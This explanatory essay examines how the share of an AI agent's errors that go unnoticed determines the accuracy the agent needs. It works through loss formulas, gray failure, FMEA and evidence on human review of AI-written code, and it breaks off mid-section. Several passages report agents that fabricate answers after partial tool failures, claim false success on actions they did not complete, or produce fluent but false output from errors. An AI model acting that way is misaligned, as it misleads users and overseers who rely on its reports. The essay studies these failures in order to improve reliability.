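# How the detectability of errors sets the reliability an AI agent needs

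## What makes an agent's error silent or visible

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text, and it completes tasks by taking actions. It queries a database, edits a file, runs code or sends a message, then reads the result and picks the next step. It acts through *tools*, which are ordinary software such as a search interface or a command line, and one task may take dozens of tool calls. The user gets finished work instead of advice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user also leaves many decisions to the agent, since a short instruction doesn't specify how to do the job or how to report on it.

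A plain success rate does not distinguish an agent's silent errors from its visible failures. A *silent error* is a wrong result or a false report that looks correct and triggers no warning. A *visible failure* is one that people notice without having to look for it, such as a crash, a failed check, a refusal, or an obviously wrong or incomplete output, so somebody redoes the task. How accurate an agent has to be before anyone can sensibly rely on it depends heavily on the proportion of its errors that are silent.

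### Three silent errors and their visible counterparts

Suppose an agent compiling a sales report needs one number from an outside database. If the database is down, the query returns an error, the agent leaves the cell empty, and the first person to open the table sees the gap. Now suppose the database is up but the agent misnames a filter. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) documents public interfaces that ignore a misnamed filter, or drop a filter value containing a typo, and still return a well-formed answer. The agent receives sales for all regions instead of the one it wanted and writes that number in the cell. The number has the right units and probably a believable size, and nothing in the table shows that it is wrong.

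The trouble in that example starts upstream of the model, which seems to be common. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the kind of tool fault mattered more than the choice of model. Agents tended to report the failure honestly after a hard denial, but they tended to invent answers when the faulty tool returned partial data.

Code allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can create both the visible error and the silent one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. In one condition, the agent's code failed the automatic checks, and a comment beside the failed checks exposed the problem. In another, the code passed every check but broke a less obvious requirement or mishandled an unusual input that ordinary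 tests leave out. To find that defect, participants had to read the code closely, reason about the requirements or write a targeted test. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The remaining pair concerns the agent's account of its own work. A customer asks a shop's agent to return an item and reads "your return request has been submitted", but the shop's database holds no return. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success*, meaning that the agent reports completing an action when the system's records show that it did not. The visible counterpart is an error message, or an agent that says it cannot process the return and passes the customer to a colleague. Server monitoring offers little help with false success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes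 such cases as ones where the agent leaves the task incomplete with no exception, no error code and no unusual delay. Rereading the agent's message doesn't reveal the error either, so the only way to find it is to check the database.

### Detectability depends on who is looking

Whether an error is silent or visible depends on the observer as well as the error. The customer gets no sign of the missing return, but a clerk can find it with one database query. Detectability depends on at least four things: who could notice the error, what they would have to look at, how much effort looking takes, and how long discovery takes.

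Dissanayake and colleagues' results show that whether people fix a silent defect depends on both the error and the observer. The share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and from 16.7% among self-described beginners to 57.1% among advanced programmers. The last two percentages are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Agents also have to detect errors in their tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, wrapped a set of test environments in a layer that injected one fault per run. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Another let the call succeed but returned a wrong value of the right type and shape, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with the silent corruption.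 They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong, so in some of the 58.8% they were probably not responding to the corruption. The six models were not at the current frontier, and another language model did the scoring (it agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample of 92 runs). Still, the gap is large, and it is plausible that, as Kraishan suggests, agents react more to the error signal than to the content of what a tool returns.

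Errors vary just as much in what an observer must check to detect them. A status light is enough to reveal a crash, but someone has to read a paragraph to see that it is wrong, and finding a missing return requires access to the records. Even careful reading misses some failures because they produce no output. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate the job of a critical reader for one production system and found that an observer that only reads content could not have detected 16 of 24 past incidents, because those failures had left nothing in front of the user.

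Careful checking also clearly uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference may be time spent repairing the defect, not finding it, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of checking is enough to catch one.

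*Discovery delay* is the time between an error and the moment a person learns of it. It depends a lot on whether anyone is waiting for the correct result. A customer who doesn't receive an expected refund will eventually complain, but people who receive a wrong regional sales figure won't be waiting for the correct one, because they believe they already have it.

Some evidence suggests that users worry most about failures they expect to miss. Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users of agents read short scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure and rate each for seriousness and ease of noticing. The kinds rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These ratings reflect expectations about written scenarios rather than measured detection, and raters may have judged some failures serious because they seemed hard to spot. The survey also found that people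 who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible. This result is hard to take at face value because anyone who experienced a failure without noticing it would not have been counted as having experienced it.

### Gray failure and fail-plausible output

Engineers who run large computer systems faced a version of this problem well before language models. *Gray Failure* (2017), by Huang, Guo and colleagues, draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service to describe components that are failing but haven't stopped. Its standard example is a server that sends a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that it is alive. If the part that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps running, the monitor shows a healthy server while customers get no service. In one kind of incident, virtual machines lost their network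 connections while heartbeats kept arriving by another route, and recovery began only after a user reported the problem.

Their definition turns on a disagreement between observers. A system experiences gray failure when at least one application that uses it observes a fault while the system's own monitor observes none. Setting the two views against each other gives four cases:

| | The application sees no problem | The application sees a problem |
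|---|---|---|
| **The monitor sees no problem** | No failure, or a minor latent one | Gray failure: the user is affected and no repair starts |
| **The monitor sees a problem** | Early warning: repair can start before anyone is affected | Ordinary failure, such as a crash: repair starts soon |

False success fits the upper right cell well, because the dashboard shows a resolved case and the customer has no refund. The wrong sales figure fits less well. The person relying on the system sees no problem either, so the error falls in the upper left cell, among systems that are working fine or nearly so. That classification is reasonable for a cloud service, whose users notice when the service is bad. But an agent often gives users information they could not easily have produced themselves, so they may have no independent way to notice an error that the monitor misses.

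Language models can also turn an internal error into output that is fluent, fitting and false. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls a system that does this *fail-plausible*. Some fault upstream, such as a rejected request, leaves an error message where the model expects source material. The model can't reliably tell the difference, so it writes a coherent document from what it was given, and the document looks normal to the reader. In Wu's own system, error messages in a cache became a confident analysis of an industry crisis.

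Wu presents fail-plausible output as an escalation of gray failure, and the comparison holds up. In the Azure incidents, the monitor missed the fault, but users still noticed it and could report it. Fail-plausible output makes users less likely to do so, because it looks like normal service. The idea comes from a single system whose own operators classified the incidents, which limits any claim about how common the pattern is, though there is little doubt that it exists.

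### The vocabulary, in one worked case

Take an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a month and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. Thirty of the 50 are visible failures, and staff redo all of them. The other 20 are silent, and a spot check finds ten before any harm follows. The *detection rate*, written *d*, is the share of an agent's errors that someone or something catches before they do harm, here 40 out of 50, or 0.8. The *uncaught error rate* is the share of all tasks that end in an error nobody catches in time:

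$$\text{uncaught error rate} = \text{error rate} \times (1 - d) = 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$$

That is ten of the thousand requests, and the accuracy the agent needs depends on how much those ten cost compared with the 40 that staff caught. An error counts as caught only if someone finds it in time, so a wrong refund that an accountant finds a year later still counts as uncaught.

An agent can decline to answer or act, which is called *abstention*, or hand the case to a person, which is called *escalation*. *Coverage* is the share of cases the agent handles itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Suppose an agent that would make 50 errors in 1,000 requests escalates the 200 it is least sure of, and those include 30 of the errors. Coverage falls to 80%, and selective risk is 20 errors in 800 cases, or 2.5%. If the agent had picked 200 requests at random, they would have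 included only about ten of the errors, and selective risk would have stayed at about 5%. Escalating the least certain cases therefore lowers selective risk only if the agent tends to be less sure of the cases it would get wrong.

Two measures describe how good those doubts are, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give formulas for both. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. They compute it by grouping results by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps with larger groups counting for more. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks right results above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong result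 in which the right one has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In numbers:

- Calibration: if eight of ten refunds marked "80% sure" are correct, the match is exact; if only five are, the stated confidence is 30 points too high.
- AUROC: if three right results score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the right result wins five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

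An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone choose which cases to escalate. This happens if the agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every result, because its confidence is then the same for correct and incorrect results.

*Review burden* is the share of an agent's output that a person must still inspect to keep uncaught errors within a set limit. If the limit is five uncaught errors per thousand outputs and ten are getting through, a reviewer who picks outputs at random and never misses an error has to read about half of them. A confidence score that is good at separating wrong outputs from correct ones would reduce this share, because the reviewer could start with the most doubtful outputs.

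In the example, ten errors got through, but a real shop wouldn't know that number because nobody caught them. A *planted error* is a known error that someone inserts on purpose to measure how often checks catch it. If the shop plants 40 wrong refunds and its checks flag 20, they probably catch about half of the errors of that kind. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks were planted errors, so the researchers could count the misses.

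### Five positions on silent errors

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. They hold roughly five positions, which overlap in practice. Some think the accuracy an agent needs depends on its uncaught errors, so it must be far more accurate in work where mistakes go unnoticed than in work where they are visible. Defenders of human review think a fallible agent can be safe enough to use if a person reads its output before anyone acts on it. Advocates of escalation would let the agent keep the cases it is likely to get right and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Others would redesign the work with tests, independent records and confirmations, so that errors are noticed without anyone having to be vigilant. And some expect better models to make silent errors so rare that most of these safeguards will not be worth building.

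## The case that uncaught errors set the required accuracy

Average accuracy counts an error that someone fixes in a minute the same as one that nobody finds. People who think uncaught errors set the required accuracy see this as the basic mistake in how buyers judge agents. Someone can redo the work when an error is caught, but an uncaught error does whatever harm follows from acting on a wrong result. So two agents that are both 95% accurate can differ greatly in usefulness, and a less accurate agent is sometimes the better one to use.

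In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models in three set-ups on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. A plain set-up got 96.2% of individual items right, and one that also had to cite its sources and state its confidence got 94.8%. But to keep the remaining errors under 1% of items, a reviewer had to read everything from the plain set-up, because its output gave no sign of where the errors were. With the slightly less accurate set-up, the reviewer could skip about half of the output, and the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. Ahuja doesn't claim that accuracy is unimportant, and 22 of the 25 configurations that passed a one-off demonstration but failed a stricter production standard had an accuracy problem.

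Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. One of Ahuja's models scored 92.7% overall but 31.9% on reconciliation. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* with a hypothetical system that has 87% mean accuracy. It might handle routine cases well and fail on the complex ones that carry most of the risk.

### The expected loss per task

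The argument can be put as a sum. Whoever runs the agent pays a checking cost *k* on every task, whether or not the task contains an error. The agent gets the task wrong with probability *e*. If it does, checks catch the error with probability *d*, and someone pays *c_r* to undo it and redo the work. With probability 1 − *d* the checks miss it, and someone pays *c_s*, the full cost of the consequences. The expected loss per task is

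$$L = k + e\,[\,d\,c_r + (1-d)\,c_s\,]$$

Let *B* be the saving per task, meaning what it would have cost a person to do the task minus what it costs to run the agent. The agent is worth using as long as *L* is no larger than *B*. Setting the two equal and solving for *e* gives the highest tolerable error rate:

$$e^* = \frac{B-k}{d\,c_r + (1-d)\,c_s}$$

The required accuracy is 1 − *e\**. If checking costs more than the agent saves, *e\** is negative and no accuracy is high enough.

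Formulas close to this one have already been published. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI draft and pays to repair any defect they find. Defects they miss are shipped and cost more downstream. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) has a similar model, in which the chance of detection rises with the effort a worker puts into checking.

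The case where checks catch every error has had the most attention, because OpenAI used it to estimate how much time its models save. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) assume that an expert reviews every output and redoes the ones that fall short. Expected time is then the model's time, plus review time, plus the failure rate times the time a person needs to do the whole task. This is the loss formula with *d* = 1. By Lijo's reading of the GDPval figures, the average task takes an expert 404 minutes and a review takes 109, so a model breaks even if only about 28% of its work is acceptable. This fits the published result for o4-mini, whose work graders rated as good as the expert's 29.1% of the time and which comes out 1.02 times as fast as an unaided expert. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis leaves out the cost of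 catastrophic mistakes. Lijo adds that it assumes perfect review, so nobody has measured the errors reviewers would miss.

### An agent that updates order records

Consider an agent that updates order records for a wholesaler. Each update saves $5 of a clerk's time. A wrong update costs $10 to correct if someone catches it and $1,000 on average if nobody does, because goods go to the wrong place or a customer gets the wrong invoice. Suppose for now that checking is free. These numbers are invented, but a business could use its own.

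| Detection rate (*d*) | Expected cost of one error | Required accuracy | Uncaught errors per 1,000 tasks at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.99 | $19.90 | 74.9% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | $109 | 95.4% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | $505 | 99.0% | 5.0 |
| 0 | $1,000 | 99.5% | 5.0 |

If checks catch every error, an agent that is wrong half the time still breaks even. When a caught error costs $10 and an uncaught one costs $1,000, letting one error in a hundred through roughly doubles the expected cost of an error and halves the tolerable error rate. If checks catch 90% of errors, the expected cost is $109, of which $100 comes from uncaught errors.

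The last column shows why this position focuses on uncaught errors. As detection falls from 0.9 to zero, the tolerable error rate drops from 46 per thousand tasks to five, but the tolerable number of uncaught errors stays close to five. The agent saves $5,000 over a thousand tasks, which pays for about five $1,000 mistakes. An agent that makes 46 errors, 41 of which the checks catch, is about as useful as one that makes five errors, none of which are caught.

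Clerks make errors too. If they make three uncaught errors per thousand updates, each also costing $1,000, replacing them avoids another $3 per update, and the accuracy an unchecked agent needs falls from 99.5% to 99.2%. Ignoring the clerks' errors would hold the agent to a stricter standard than the people it replaces. Lijo accounts for them by counting *excess* escaped defects, meaning the share of finished work with a defect when people use the AI minus the share when they don't.

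### What checking costs

The assumption that checking is free was a simplification. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. A detection rate therefore means little without the matching false alarm rate, and *k* should include the losses from those false alarms.

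Suppose the wholesaler's checks catch 90% of wrong updates but also flag a fifth of the correct ones, and each false alarm costs $10 to clear up. That adds about $2 to every task and raises the required accuracy from 95.4% to 97.2%, which is still far easier to reach than the 99.5% an unchecked agent needs. The checks save about $891 for each error the agent makes, so they are worth $2 per task only if the agent errs on more than about 0.22% of tasks. With these numbers, the wholesaler should use the agent without checks if its error rate is below 0.22%, use it with checks if the rate is between 0.22% and about 2.8%, and keep the clerks if the rate is higher.

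The formula treats *e* and *d* as separate quantities, but people probably check less when they expect fewer errors. In Lijo's model, a worker who weighs checking time against the consequences of missed defects lets through the same share of defective work however good the AI is, until it is good enough not to check at all. If finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it loses 600 minutes, that share is 0.85%. If the AI's error rate then improved from 10% to 2%, detection would fall from about 92% to 58% and just as many errors would get through. These figures are derived rather than observed, and they depend on assumptions about how quickly checking turns up defects. In Lijo's small test of the model, an AI reviewer tended to check either everything or nothing. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that the detection rate will stay the same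 when the agent improves.

The person who decides how much to check is often not the person who pays for a missed error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi show that delegating to an AI can benefit a worker while harming the institution, even when the worker behaves rationally. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that as automation gets cheaper and checking doesn't, firms face pressure to deploy agents without verifying their work, and hidden risks accumulate. In the wholesaler's case, a department that bears only $100 of each $1,000 mistake would accept an unchecked agent that is 95% accurate, but the company as a whole needs 99.5%.

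### Errors over a chain of steps

Agents rarely do one thing at a time. Consider a task of 20 steps in which each step goes wrong 2% of the time, any uncaught error spoils the result, and errors at different steps are independent. If nothing catches the errors, the share of runs that finish clean is

$$(1-0.02)^{20} = 66.8\%$$

If checks catch 90% of the errors and someone successfully redoes the step each time, only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and the share is

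$$(1-0.02 \times 0.1)^{20} = 96.1\%$$

Without checks, the agent would have to make a tenth as many errors to get the same result. The gap widens as runs get longer. Over 100 steps, 81.9% of checked runs finish with no uncaught errors, compared with 13.3% of unchecked runs.

The 96.1% figure assumes that every caught error is fixed. If only half are, the share of clean 20-step runs falls to 80.2%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) suggests that agents can notice mistakes without being able to fix them. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, because they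 had little feedback on whether a fix had worked. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so feedback doesn't account for the whole gap.

*c_r* also grows with the delay between an error and its detection. If a check after step 20 finds an error from step 3, the agent may have to redo almost the whole run.

The assumption that steps fail independently is also shaky. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence, and cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If errors cluster in the same runs, more than 66.8% of unchecked runs finish without errors for the same average error rate. But the 96.1% figure becomes less plausible, because an agent that failed a step for a systematic reason will probably fail it again on the redo, and a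 checker built on the same model may miss the same error.

### Detection scores in failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in other industries have long treated detectability as a separate component of risk. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the aerospace, automotive and medical device industries use, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and gives each three scores. *Severity* is how bad the consequences are, *occurrence* is how often the failure happens, and *detection* is how likely the failure is to get past existing checks. Teams commonly score each from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiply the three into a *risk priority number*. A failure with severity 8, occurrence 2 and detection 9 scores 144. An equally severe failure that is much more frequent but easy to spot, with scores of 8, 6 and 2, gets 96 and ranks lower.

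The product corresponds to the part of the loss formula for uncaught errors, *e* × (1 − *d*) × *c_s*. FMEA has no separate term for the cost of caught errors or of checking, and its numbers are much cruder. A detection score of 10 doesn't mean that a failure is ten times as likely to escape as one scored 1, so the products rank failures roughly but don't give an expected loss. The scores also depend on who assigns them, and *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to make them less subjective.

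People who adapt FMEA to AI don't always keep the detection score. Pan and colleagues list detection signals for each failure mode, such as missing citations for invented claims. Boston and colleagues instead rate severity, probability and exposure. This suits their purpose of sorting failures that a monitor has already flagged, but their ranking can't cover failures that no monitor picks up. In their own test system, which had known integration defects, the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberately inserted errors from clean ones.

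### When uncaught errors do little harm

Many uncaught errors never matter. A slightly clumsy summary, for example, may go unnoticed because it was good enough for its purpose. When experts re-rated the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including only about 3% catastrophic. If most of the errors a benchmark counts don't matter, requiring 99.5% accuracy is unreasonable.

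The formula accounts for this, since *c_s* is an average that includes the harmless cases. If an uncaught error costs the wholesaler less than the $10 redo, catching it isn't worthwhile. On this view, an agent that makes only errors like that doesn't need to be very accurate. But a few costly errors can raise the average a lot. If 97 of every 100 uncaught errors cost nothing and the other three cost $10,000 each, *c_s* is $300 and an unchecked agent still needs to be 98.3% accurate.

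I would go further for errors that could ruin someone, because expected loss is a misleading average for them. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in an uncaught error costing $300,000. That is $3 per task, less than the $5 saving, so the agent passes the break-even test. But over 10,000 tasks, the wholesaler has nearly a 10% chance of at least one such loss. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason and treat it as a hard constraint, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise get a good average. A business exposed to such losses needs a cap on the rate of uncaught ruinous errors as well as the break-even calculation.

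### When detection varies with the kind of error

A single value of *d* covers both errors that checks almost always find and errors that they almost never find. The agents in Kraishan's fault-injection tests reacted to explicit tool errors far more often than to plausible wrong values. Lijo planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had an AI reviewer look for them. The reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, which leave a telltale duplicate in the draft, and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds, such as a figure from the wrong period. Improving a check doesn't necessarily help it find new kinds of errors. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, raising the AI's detection of the error types it could flag from 80% to 100% left the other types undetected.

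This objection seriously weakens the simple calculation. Suppose the order-records agent errs on 2% of tasks. Nine in ten of those errors are minor ones that would cost $100 each if uncaught, and checks catch 99% of them. The rest would cost $9,100 each, and checks catch only 10% of them. The overall detection rate is about 90% and the average cost of an uncaught error is $1,000, matching the figures in the table. The formula gives an expected loss of about $2.16 per task, well under the $5 saving. Calculating the loss separately for each kind of error gives $16.58, which is well over the saving.

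The error is averaging *c_s* over all the agent's mistakes instead of only the undetected ones, which here are mostly the expensive ones and cost about $8,300 on average. It is safer to give each kind of error its own *e*, *d*, *c_r* and *c_s* and add up the losses. This problem strengthens the case against average accuracy, because it shows that an average detection rate can be misleading in the same way.

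The users Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected serious errors to often be hard to catch as well, but how often this happens is an empirical question. Wu's record of incidents in one production system suggests where hard-to-catch errors may occur. The failures that took longest to discover were in the connections between parts, such as between the code repository and the deployed version, rather than inside the complicated components.

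### When nobody knows *d* or *c_s*

The most practical objection is that the formula requires two numbers that hardly anyone has. Worse, the obvious way of estimating *d* is biased. A manager who counts only reported errors will underestimate the error rate and conclude that checks catch everything. If the order-records agent errs on 2% of tasks and the checks catch half of those errors, the manager sees a 1% error rate and estimates a loss of ten cents per task, when the true loss is $10.10.

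The cost of an uncaught error is also hard to estimate. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) propose assigning a dollar "price of error" to a model's mistakes. For medical diagnosis, they multiply the typical malpractice payout by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a malpractice suit. They report a result of about $1,000, but the numbers they use give $333. A bigger problem is that patients who never learn of a mistake never sue, so the method prices silent errors at zero. The true cost to patients could be many times higher.

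Defenders of the formula can fairly reply that using it doesn't require an exact value for *c_s*, only a view on whether it lies above or below the point where the decision flips. Lijo calls that point the *break-even defect cost*, and calculates it for an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to lie just beyond its abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Dividing the time saved by the increase in the error rate gives about 47 minutes, so using the AI was worthwhile only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. Few people would need a precise estimate of *c_s* to decide against using the AI for that task.

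The same approach works for *d*. If the order-records agent errs on 2% of tasks and an uncaught error costs $1,000, its checks must catch at least 76% of errors for it to break even. Testing whether the checks reach 76% is much easier than measuring their exact detection rate, and planted errors can help. When the cost is uncertain as well, Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of values to see whether the decision changes. It does for the wholesaler, whose required accuracy at a detection rate of 0.9 rises from 73.7% if an uncaught error costs $100 to 99.5% if it costs $10,000. A rough estimate of *c_s* is therefore worth getting before debating a few points of benchmark accuracy.

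Better detection also makes the accuracy requirement easier to verify. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, an auditor must find no mistakes in 598 updates to show with 95% confidence that an unchecked agent errs on no more than 0.5% of updates. If the wholesaler knows that its checks catch 90% of errors, 64 updates without a mistake are enough to show that the agent meets the looser requirement of 95.4% accuracy. In both cases the auditor has to compare each update with the customer's actual order.

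## The case for relying on human review

If checks catch nine in ten of its errors, the wholesaler's agent needs to be only 95.4% accurate instead of 99.5%. Defenders of human review think it is the sensible way to use agents that aren't reliable enough to work alone. The agent does the work, and a person reads it before anyone acts on it and corrects some of the mistakes.

Reviewing work is usually much quicker than producing it. On the average GDPval task, a review took roughly a quarter of the time an expert needed to do the job. For some work the gap is far wider. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is pessimistic about human oversight in general, but it gives protein structures and mathematical proofs as cases of "easy verification". People can safely use such an answer without understanding how the system found it, because they can check it. The first AI products to spread widely produced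 chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds.

Organisations also know how to review work. A partner signs off a junior lawyer's draft, programmers read each other's changes before release, and nobody requires the junior to be right 99.5% of the time. Legislators rely on human review too. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people who can detect and address anomalies to oversee high-risk AI systems (Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*).

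There is some evidence that reviewers do better work when they have more time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more applications, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. This also means that review gets worse when time is short, and most of the dispute about relying on human review is over whether reviewers will have enough time.

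### How much a worker chooses to check

The model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, by Huang and colleagues, describes when review works and when it doesn't. A worker gets a task right with probability *p_w*, and the AI gets it right with probability *p_a*. If she gives the task to the AI, she chooses how much effort *s* to spend checking, from 0 to 1, and her chance of noticing an error is *φ(s)*. When she notices one, she redoes the task herself. The chance that the finished work is right is then

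$$p = p_a + (1-p_a)\,\varphi(s)\,p_w$$

Reviewers detect more errors with more effort, but with diminishing returns. A first look finds the obvious mistakes, while finding more requires recomputing the answer or asking a specialist. The model leaves out false alarms by assuming that the reviewer never redoes correct work.

What checking is worth to the worker depends on what she gains if the task succeeds (*b*), what she loses if it fails (*ℓ*), the cost of doing the task herself (*C_w*) and the cost of checking (*C_v*):

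$$(1-p_a)\,[(b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w]\,\varphi(s) - C_v(s)$$

A reviewer adds effort until a little more would no longer be worth it to her. The institution makes a similar judgment, but it usually has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of her effort, so it would like her to check more than she does.

An illustrative example from Huang and colleagues shows the case for human review at its strongest. The AI is right 65% of the time, and the worker alone is right 75% of the time. In their model, a worker who checks fairly well, and who would need 2.5 units of effort to do the task herself, catches 58% of the AI's errors. The finished work is then right 80% of the time, more often than if she did the task herself, and takes her less than half the effort. The institution would prefer her to check as hard as she can, which would catch 67% of the errors.

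Someone who is bad at spotting the AI's errors does no checking on the same task, because even the first bit of checking takes more effort than it is worth to her. She still uses the AI because it saves her 2.5 units of effort, and the share of work that is right falls from 75% to 65%. This happens even though she is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI.

A better AI can lower the quality of the work. Suppose another poor checker is fast, so the task takes her only 0.75 units of effort. With the 65% AI, she does the work by hand. If the AI improves to 72%, still below her own 75%, she delegates everything without checking, and quality drops by three points. The change is abrupt because in the basic model a worker always does best by delegating everything or nothing.

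Paying people to check can help, but only if the institution can observe real checking, which is much harder to record than a click on "approve". In Huang and colleagues' calculations, rewarding observable effort widens the range of workers who check and shrinks the range in which quality falls.

The model is theoretical and has been applied to data only once, on a small sample. Huang and colleagues fitted it to a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI, and inferred that she caught 9% of the AI's errors. That figure comes from a difference of one case, as the AI alone got 14 right and the clinician using it got 15. It shows how one could estimate detection, but it is almost no evidence of how good clinicians are at it.

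### A company that doubled its output

Review of agents' work has been measured most closely at scale in software. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can inspect before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

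At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. Part of the increase reflects a company-wide trend, and their more cautious estimate of the gain from using AI is 1.46 times. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Yet the usual warning signs barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues count as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that *revert* (undo) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

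A defender of human review could reasonably call this a success, but the review process had also changed. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Since volume tripled, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

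The flat revert rate can't show whether this did any harm, because people only revert a change after they find something wrong with it. Suppose 4% of merged changes contain a serious defect and people later find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%, and another 2% of changes have a defect nobody has found. If lighter review doubles the share of defective changes to 8% and people find only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share with an undiscovered defect rises to 6%. If volume also grows 3.1 times, from 1,000 changes to 3,100, the number of undiscovered defects rises from 20 to 186.

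These numbers are invented, but both rates could plausibly move together. People who never read a piece of code are less likely to notice when it misbehaves. Most of the AI-written code was also only a few months old when the study ended, so subtle defects had little time to surface. He and his colleagues acknowledge that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability, and they claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right to me, because a flood of obviously broken code would have shown up, but a rise in silent errors might not have.

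The evidence from this company suggests that reviewers had run out of time rather than stopped taking AI-written code seriously. When changes by the same author in the same month were compared, the AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that changes from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human-written ones.

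Other projects look less careful. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people made with AI closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, the human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI than for those without, though the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For the group it calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before coding agents arrived. None of these studies measured how many errors the reviewers caught, which requires experiments with known errors.

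### When producing gets cheaper and checking doesn't

What happened at the software company is roughly what *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts for the economy as a whole. The cost of producing work with AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost for a person to verify it follows a different formula:

$$c_H = w\,\frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

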